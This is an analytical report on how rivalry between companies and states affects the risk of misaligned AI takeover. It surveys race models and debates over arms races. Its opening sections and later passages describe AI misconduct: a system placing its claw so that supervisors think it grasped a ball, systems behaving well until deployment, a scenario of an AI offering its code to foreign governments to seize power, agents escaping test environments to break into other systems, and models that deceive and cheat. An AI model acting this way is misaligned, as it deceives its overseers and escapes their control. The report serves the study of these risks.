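# Upstream and Downstream Effects of Human Conflict on Misaligned AI Takeover

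## What the two effects are and where the line between them falls

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened, and researchers disagree about how likely one is. They also disagree about whether competition and fighting among humans matter. Some writers count rivalry between companies and between states among the main causes of the danger. Others think it hardly matters, because an AI far more capable than people could defeat a united humanity about as easily as a divided one.

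AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, argues by analogy that human conflict is irrelevant. Humans would beat the world's chimpanzees, it says in *AI can win a conflict against us*, even if all the chimpanzees banded together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote in the 2023 TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that governments should make it clear that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool".

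Many serious people discuss arms races. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would bring three dangers: a rival might win, war might break out, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also include great-power war and loss of control among the risks of a race, and add damage to liberal democracy.

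These writers may be talking about different stages. Someone can believe that human divisions make no difference once a superintelligence moves against us and still think they matter a great deal beforehand. Yudkowsky also called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs (the computations that produce new AI models), with no exception for militaries, and wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. That advice makes little sense unless rivalry between states can wreck the ban. But he denied that anyone could win the race, since whoever built a superintelligence first would die along with everyone else. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, takes the same position. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast summarised Soares's view as extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding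 freeze.

### Misalignment, takeover and speed

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) instead call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with what people widely want from AI, such as honesty and harmlessness. Under either definition, misalignment usually starts in training, because developers reward a system for behaviour that looks right to them, which is only a proxy for what they want. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, a system being trained to grab a ball with a claw learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the human supervisors thought it had grasped the ball.

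A more capable system could behave well throughout training because good behaviour gets it deployed, then act differently afterwards. Haste worries people in large part because catching such a system takes time and testing. An AI would not need malice or consciousness to do harm. As Rendall and colleagues explain, it could harm people as a by-product of consuming resources they need, and more power would help it toward almost any goal it had.

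Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. There are at least two accounts of how this might happen. In the older one, which Ngo and colleagues trace to Yudkowsky, a few AIs rapidly invent and deploy technologies much more powerful than anything humans control. Many other researchers worry more that humans will gradually lose control as millions or billions of AI copies work across society and people hand over one decision after another. The term "fast takeover" covers only cases in which AIs finish seizing control before human institutions can organise a response.

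Takeoff speed, the pace at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is separate from the speed of a takeover. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* contrasts a world in which AI passes the human level gradually, leaving many systems of about equal strength, with a "hard takeoff" in which the jump is sudden. The usual mechanism proposed for a sudden jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. A fast takeoff makes a fast takeover easier to imagine, but either can happen without the other. AI abilities might grow over a decade and the seizure of power still take a week, as a coup can follow years of quiet preparation. An AI that became superhuman overnight might also judge it prudent to wait before seizing power.

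The last of the basic terms is decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A state that hopes for such an advantage, or fears that a rival will get it, has a reason to hurry. An AI that already had one would have little need to exploit human conflicts. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, by many different paths. If takeover is harder than that, an AI deciding whether to attempt it faces a much more complicated choice, and the state of human politics could become one of the things it has to consider.

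### Drawing the line

The *first dangerous system* is the first misaligned AI that is both able and inclined to attempt a takeover with a real chance of success. The upstream effect of human conflict is its effect on whether anyone builds and deploys such a system, and on how they build it. The downstream effect is its effect on whether a takeover attempt succeeds once the system exists. "Human conflict" here means competition or hostility between groups of humans, from commercial rivalry to war. It excludes struggles between humans and an AI, though some of the same theory applies to them.

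This report uses "upstream" and "downstream" for convenience. Writers on takeover do not seem to use the terms in this sense, though several draw a similar distinction in other words. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The second question is about downstream effects and the third is about upstream effects. The difficulty of alignment partly determines how much harm haste can do before that system is built.

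Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closer still to the two-stage division. Competition between developers appears there among the causes of bad decisions to deploy. Takeoff, warning shots and the contest for power come under a separate heading, "correction", which concerns whether humans can recover after things have begun to go wrong. The report's argument is a chain in which each premise is conditional on the ones before it:

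- Building powerful AI agents that can plan and understand power becomes possible and affordable.
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
- This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
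- That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

For the purpose of sorting the effects of conflict, a shorter chain will do. Let *B* be the event that someone builds and deploys a dangerous system, and *S* the event that its attempt at takeover succeeds. Then

P(takeover) = P(B) × P(S given B)

This is the rule for the probability that two things both happen, so it holds whatever one thinks about AI. Carlsmith's premises about feasibility, incentives and difficulty contribute to *B*, and the one about disempowerment is roughly *S*. The premise about great damage belongs partly to *B* and partly to *S*, because a system has to be deployed before it can do a trillion dollars of harm. The final premise is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be and has no counterpart in the formula.

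Other ways of dividing the risk are less useful here. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂) and that its goals are misaligned (p₃). It then adds p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄ for a second route to disaster, in which the AI that takes over has aligned goals but humans cannot correct it (p₄). This is reasonable for an economist's purposes, but p₂ combines the probability that someone deploys a system capable of takeover with the probability that the system then succeeds. A war might raise one and lower the other.

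Conflict can raise or lower either factor. It could raise P(B) by making developers hurry, or lower it if one state's interference slows another's programme. It could raise P(S given B) by letting an AI play humans off against each other. It could also lower P(S given B), because rivals keep separate networks and armed forces, and an AI that had compromised one side's would not automatically control the other's. An argument about how strong a superintelligence would be is relevant to P(S given B) but not directly to P(B).

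The two factors are not independent. A secret project is more likely to miss a flaw, and the same secrecy could make outsiders slower to react when the flaw appears. Haste, by contrast, might produce a clumsier system that makes its attempt too early and fails. Whether a system has "a real chance of success" also depends on the world around it as well as on its abilities. An AI shut inside a laboratory, with nobody to persuade and nothing to hack, may have no such chance until its developers give it wider access, which is why deployment normally marks the line. But a world at war might give a real chance to an AI that a calmer world would have contained. Conflict can therefore move the line earlier, as well as affect what happens on either side of it.

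The formula also simplifies by covering only a single attempt. If the first dangerous system tries and fails, developers may build others, and the failure becomes part of the upstream history of the next one. Rivals who had seen a near miss might agree to stop, or they might blame each other for it and carry on.

### Which conflicts touch which stage

Rivalry between companies acts mostly upstream. Rendall and colleagues write that market competition, like arms races, could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the awkward position of industry leaders who voice concern about extinction while their companies go on competing. In a gradual takeover, however, the same rivalry would also act downstream. Ngo and colleagues mention that companies and governments might cede control to AIs little by little for efficiency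 and competitiveness. A firm that took decisions back from its AI systems would then risk falling behind firms that didn't.

An arms race between states affects both stages more clearly. Upstream, Rendall and colleagues expect it to shorten the time available for alignment work, draw money away from safety research, make joint research between the rivals much harder and encourage secrecy. They doubt that a full race is under way. The US and Chinese governments have not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public behaviour does not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. But in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and talk of a race could start one. For the downstream stage, they cite a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which an AI sends its source code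 and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. This would work only if one of those governments wanted to overtake its rivals.

A crisis is a confrontation that could become a war but has not yet. *Great power conflict*, a forum essay, lists fear of other states' capabilities and uncertainty about relative power among the risk factors for a clash between major states, and an AI race would increase both. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the obvious flashpoint. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) warns that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to automate decisions prematurely, and that pressure would be greatest in a crisis. The survey also notes that AI may make it harder to tell where an attack came from. This point is about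 human aggressors, but it also applies to the downstream stage, because a government that expects a cyberattack from its rival might well blame the rival for something an AI had done.

It is hard to tell whether the upstream effect of open war would raise or lower the risk of takeover. Fighting over Taiwan could cut the supply of chips and delay all AI developers. It could also put AI research under military command, and a contributor to the 2022 forum discussion *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* thought that militarised research would introduce biases into how developers train their systems. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, expected the powers that survived a nuclear war to be more fearful and hostile, and so more willing to rush for powerful AI. A commenter replied that survivors might dread dangerous technology and take more care. Neither had much evidence, and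 it is difficult to see what evidence there could be.

Limited force is a special case because a state might use it to prevent *B*. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Readers discussing his article cited Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war, and one replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. The downstream effects of war look more straightforwardly harmful. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that conflict in general erodes international trust and cooperation and leaves humanity less able to deal with other catastrophes, which would include an attempted takeover.

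Civil war comes up mainly in a historical analogy for the downstream stage. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for AI takeover, describes how Francisco Pizarro, with a few hundred Spaniards, captured the emperor Atahualpa and exploited a civil war already under way in the Inca Empire. Civil war could also have an upstream effect, since a country that led in AI might lose the ability to regulate its laboratories, or lose the laboratories themselves.

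## The view that rivalry makes the first dangerous systems worse

A race between companies or states can do harm without a war, and long before an AI tries to take control. The case for this view starts from a claim, which Rendall and colleagues state flatly, that building human-level AI with no regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If they are right, a developer that badly wants to be first has a reason to skimp on safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

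### How a race does harm

The most obvious harm is that racing leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a race that doubles the pace of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Each generation of models is then replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and to use it as a research assistant. They finish less work at every level of capability, so developers know less about safety when they reach the dangerous levels.

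Supporters of racing reply that alignment research depends on capable models, so slowing capabilities would also slow safety. The halving argument mostly still holds, because it is about the amount of safety work done per generation of models, not per year. It would fail if researchers needed only weeks with a model to learn nearly everything they could from it, which seems unlikely for subtle failures such as deception.

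A race can also make completed safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the most capable system it could handle safely is more capable than any it has built. Much safety research consists of tests that warn a developer when it is about to build a system too capable for it to handle safely, but a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from the warning.

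Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect fierce competitors to put most of their human and AI labour into raising capabilities and fending each other off, leaving less for the technical problems of alignment. Nobody knows how much labour those problems will take, so a developer that races is betting that the reduced amount will be enough.

Their argument about secrecy is less technical. A race gives each developer a reason to hide its research ideas so that competitors can't copy them. But many remedies for AI risk are social: legislation, rules that keep dangerous people away from powerful systems, or an understanding between the United States and China that the loser of a race will not start a war. These take time and require legislators and the public to know what developers are doing. This is mainly an argument about accountability. A secret project could in principle test its systems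 very thoroughly, but fewer people could notice a mistake, and nobody outside could insist on fixing it.

A race might well produce secrecy that keeps information from the public but not from the rival it is aimed at. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies currently cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. They put the companies' security at level two or three of five, where level five would withstand the most serious state operations. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.

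Finally, rivalry harms cooperation on safety research. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues conclude that every state has a reason to share its alignment methods, even with an enemy. Cooperation makes whoever deploys first more likely to know how to align the system; without it, one country may have the solution while the other has the first dangerous system. They add that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone, and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

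They also cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This supports their proposal, but it also shows that bitter rivals can share safety technology while still arming against each other. Of the harms a race does, the failure to share safety technology is probably the one governments could most easily avoid.

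### A model in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about skimping into a small piece of game theory, and later modellers have built on it. Their race works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
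3. A team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. With probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that hits everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The last symbol, *e*, is enmity. It runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a team that gives up all its precautions gains as much as it would from one extra unit of capability. Differences in capability therefore outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners when µ is large. When µ is close to zero, skipping precautions decides the race, and in equilibrium the teams take none.

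The clearest case is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It would then own a project worth about *s* − *D* to it. If it holds back, the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

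*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

This rearranges to *es* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, and safety cannot exceed 1, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues, who write the lead as Δ, reach the same result. The top team's safety is Δ/*e* when that ratio is below 1, and complete otherwise.

Here is what the formula gives for a lead of 0.2:

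| Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to the runner-up of holding back | Value to the runner-up of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row, and only the hostility changes. The last two columns match because the leader raises its safety just until the runner-up is indifferent between overtaking and holding back. In the middle row, if the leader tried for a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake with safety just under 0.4, which beats the 0.36 it would get by holding back. So the leader stays at 0.5.

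In this equilibrium, the leader cuts its precautions to keep a close runner-up from overtaking it, so the runner-up does harm even though it never takes the lead. The formula also shows why a longer lead is safer. Advocates of racing rely on this when they argue that a country should get well ahead and then give up some of its lead to be more cautious.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even its own capability. They thought this second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

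With no information, every team picks the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. It also loses about ε/*n*, because it has a one-in-*n* chance of being the winner and bearing the extra risk. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. More enmity (*e*) and more teams (*n*) both lower safety.

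Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a few sample races:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes things worse, as the first two rows show, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities ranging up to 5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

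Surprisingly, the columns show that ignorance is safest, and in the first row each increase in knowledge raises the danger. A team that knows nothing about its rivals expects that a small cut in safety will rarely change who wins, but if it knows a rival is right behind, it can see that a small cut will decide the race. More secrecy is not always safer, however, because in the third row, where enmity is lower, full information is safer than partial information.

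The information in the model is about *c*, how good a team is at building AI, so this result is not an argument against outside scrutiny of safety. An auditor who checks precautions is looking at *s*. The model contains no auditor, and adding one helps a lot. Suppose the auditor can stop anyone from deploying a system with safety below 0.7. In the worst row of the earlier table (*D* = 0.2, *e* = 1), the leader could then hold its safety at 0.9 instead of 0.2, because a runner-up would have to go below the permitted minimum to overtake it.

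In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a test for dangerous abilities also shows how capable a system is. It seems sensible to let inspectors see more than competitors do. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Since trust is one way to lower enmity, hiding capabilities could leave *e* high enough to cancel out any benefit from ignorance.

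### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought this too strong an assumption and added luck. Two states race, and the first one wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. With *m* = 1, a state whose *k* is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time, and with *m* = 10 it wins 88% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain, as in the original model.

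Allowing for luck changes the result about information. Both states relax if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and both cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. So in most of their cases it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in *Information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, that public knowledge stops a state from wrongly believing that it is behind. They give the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how little progress Germany had made.

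It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. If the first dangerous system is a larger version of models that companies already know how to build, the race is probably highly decisive, and the older warning about information still applies. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety. The danger is therefore greater if the losing project continues and can cause a disaster of its own.

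*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. In each period, a state's technical knowledge may grow, and the state decides whether to deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. If it deploys, it can choose a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. Unlike the runner-up in the 2013 model, a state that is behind may deploy first.

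The effect of the gap on risk therefore depends on enmity and on the laggard's capability. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners wouldn't help, it doesn't cut them, and the risk is lower than in a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is some way back but could still win by leaving the track. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental support for the same worry.

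Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can raise the total risk. If a safety discovery makes a powerful version of the technology somewhat less dangerous, a state that would have deployed a weaker version may deploy the powerful one instead. Past a certain level of safety, this stops happening and further improvements reduce the risk. That point comes sooner between bitter enemies. States on better terms need a larger improvement before they switch to the riskier version, so a modest discovery can do more harm between them.

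Most of the quantities in their model can raise or lower risk, but enmity either raises it or has no effect. Armstrong and colleagues found the same, which makes this the most robust result in this group of models.

In most of these games, a team that stops racing also stops generating risk. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a variant in which the danger persists after firms stop, because the systems they have already built are still running. The rate at which risk grows with further progress then restrains firms, but a severe risk that stays constant does not. Raising the risk uniformly makes the race last longer, because firms that already face a high chance of catastrophe have little future left to protect. In the paper's basic model, where stopping ends the danger, raising the risk uniformly always makes the race shorter.

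### The Manhattan trap

All these models assume a race. Katzke and Futerman ask whether a rational state would enter one, and argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to get it will have a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, a rival government would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres and chip plants before the project was finished.

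Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the project to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they aren't racing and there is no need to beat them. They might not know how far along the project is, but very large data centres are hard to hide. Or they might think they have a good enough chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

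Their argument about losing control has the same structure. An AI that could overpower every army on Earth would be just as much of a threat to the country that built it. For one state to gain such an advantage before others could catch up or interfere, AI would probably have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on one system might then fail on its successor, with little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman don't say how likely loss of control is, but they say that anyone who expects AI to bring this military advantage should expect a higher risk than they otherwise would.

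This argument is strong against the people it addresses, but weak against a company racing for market share or a government that wants a general lead in technology and has no theory about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that wanting a general lead was still the dominant position in American politics in 2024.

Rendall and colleagues also show how a government could race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, knowingly exposing everyone to the 10% risk. The strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could come to accept double-digit risks for this reason.

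### Prisoner's dilemma or failure of trust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence turn this into a trust dilemma, in which a state would rather hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the views of racing's supporters. They lower the value of a mutual race because of the catastrophic risks, then lower the value of racing alone because even the winner may not come to dominate.

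Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, work out when each description is right. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

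A country that accelerates against a rival at the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the loss is larger, but mutual acceleration is stable too, however terrible the catastrophe. This is because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will lose *c* whether or not it also accelerates, and accelerating improves its odds of coming first.

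The table compares these payoffs. The RAND rows use illustrative values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2.

| Source of payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
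| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The two sets of payoffs require very different amounts of trust. On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, which is why they believe that far from perfect inspections could still sustain an agreement. In the RAND model, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back is the gain from accelerating divided by *c*. That is two-thirds at *c* = 3, which would take much better inspections, and at *c* = 1 no amount of confidence is enough.

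Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs help their case less than they suggest. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. They seem to recognise that the matrix isn't enough to prove their case, and they take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They argue that no state is ever in that position, because a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can still use diplomacy or threats to slow the other down.

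Other game theorists have looked for ways out of the dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) extends a series of such games to include cumulative dangers such as misalignment, and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries if the laggard agrees to stay away from one kind of technology. Under some conditions, neither side would want to break the bargain.

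Timing may be the hardest part of sustaining restraint. Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version of the race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in any given round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that moving at a steady pace also brings better returns in the meantime. If the prize outweighs the perceived risk, restraint tends to break down as AGI gets close, which is when the developers of the first dangerous system would be making their most important decisions.

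### What the models take for granted

The most important assumption is that safety slows development. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every unit of caution subtracts a unit from a team's score. In the RAND model, a country speeds up by moving resources away from reducing risk, which always increases the danger. If careful developers were just as fast, the leader in the worked example could choose full safety at any level of enmity, and rivalry would do no harm in this way.

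The trade-off may sometimes be weak. Customers and armies want systems that do what they are told, so some alignment work also makes a better product. Abraham and colleagues mention that a hasty programme might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and lose its momentum. But there is very likely some trade-off. A company that postpones a release for three months of testing loses that time, and research on failures that haven't happened yet does little for this year's sales.

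The models also assume that the players agree about the danger. A team in the 2013 model knows that safety of 0.5 means an even chance of disaster, and accepts it because it wants to win. Real developers disagree widely about the risks. One that thinks the danger is imaginary will skip precautions even without a rival, and a government that made peace between the competitors would not fix that. If carelessness comes mostly from disbelief, these models overstate how much of the problem is due to conflict. However, a race also gives developers a motive to dismiss the danger, and leaves less time to find out who is wrong.

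Finally, the numbers in the models, including the 80% chance of disaster in the worked example, are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1, or knows how much capability a laboratory gains by halving its precautions. The models can support a claim about the direction of the effect, which is that more hostility means less safety when precautions reduce capability and the rivals are closely matched. Showing whether real laboratories and governments behave this way would require evidence about their conduct.

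## The view that rivalry can make the first systems safer

The race models predict harm only if precautions slow development, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they slow it much. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have also delayed the company by weeks to months, and a steadier developer might avoid such setbacks and finish just as soon. If that is typical, a company that wants to win already has a reason to be careful, and rivalry does little harm.

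However, this rewards developers only for preventing failures that show up early, not for guarding against a system that behaves well until deployment. Flaws that stay hidden in this way probably matter most for a takeover.

### Spending a lead on caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case for an American lead in his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an intelligence explosion during which developers might need to wait six months for more assurance that their systems were safe, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment research. He argued that a country two years ahead of its rivals would have time to do this, while a lead of only two months would leave no margin. He thought a safety treaty was unrealistic because any signatory could gain a decisive advantage by secretly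 starting a crash programme. He therefore saw a long American lead as perhaps the only hope for safety. Once the United States was clearly winning, he suggested, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

This agrees with the *D*/*e* formula, in which a longer lead supports more safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adds an account of what developers would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he would let democracies slow down only by the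 length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*

The time available depends on the length of the American lead. Parrack puts the lead in research at only a few months, but estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* also treats computing power as the most important ingredient, and partly credits US export controls for the lead.

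Unlike a lead in months, an advantage in chips doesn't run out while the leader waits, as long as export controls hold. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Those figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. If so, the laboratory could match its rival's pace with two-sevenths of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. With four-sevenths, it would still do research about 40% faster than its rival.

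So a lead can provide time and spare computers for more careful work, but it may not provide enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland's group has modelled a rule requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The group estimates the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China didn't slow down too, even this modest rule could use up most of a few months' lead.

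A leader might also choose not to use its lead to slow down. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, but this is a chief executive's account of his own firm. Governments may be even harder to persuade. Hsiao reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) that President Trump described Amodei's proposal as a conspiracy that benefits China. A government that wants a lead because it fears China may, for the same reason, refuse to give any of it up.

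The leading country also has to know how long its lead is. Bauschard complains that Amodei never defines a lead, and points out that the United States could have the best model while China has better robots and more AI in its factories. Officials who can't measure their lead will probably assume it is short, because underestimating a rival looks like a worse mistake than overestimating one.

Theft could erase the American lead. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy research secrets, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a thief who copied an automated AI researcher could run its own intelligence explosion with fewer precautions and overtake the developer it had robbed. An American slowdown would then give the lead to a less careful developer.

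The last problem is that racing to gain a lead leaves less time before deployment. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of capability in 48 months and its rival in 54. The leader can use its six-month lead to delay deployment until month 54. Now suppose the leader doubles its speed and the rival speeds up by half in response. They reach that level in months 24 and 36. The lead has doubled to a year, but even if the leader uses all of it, deployment comes in month 36, a year and a half earlier than before.

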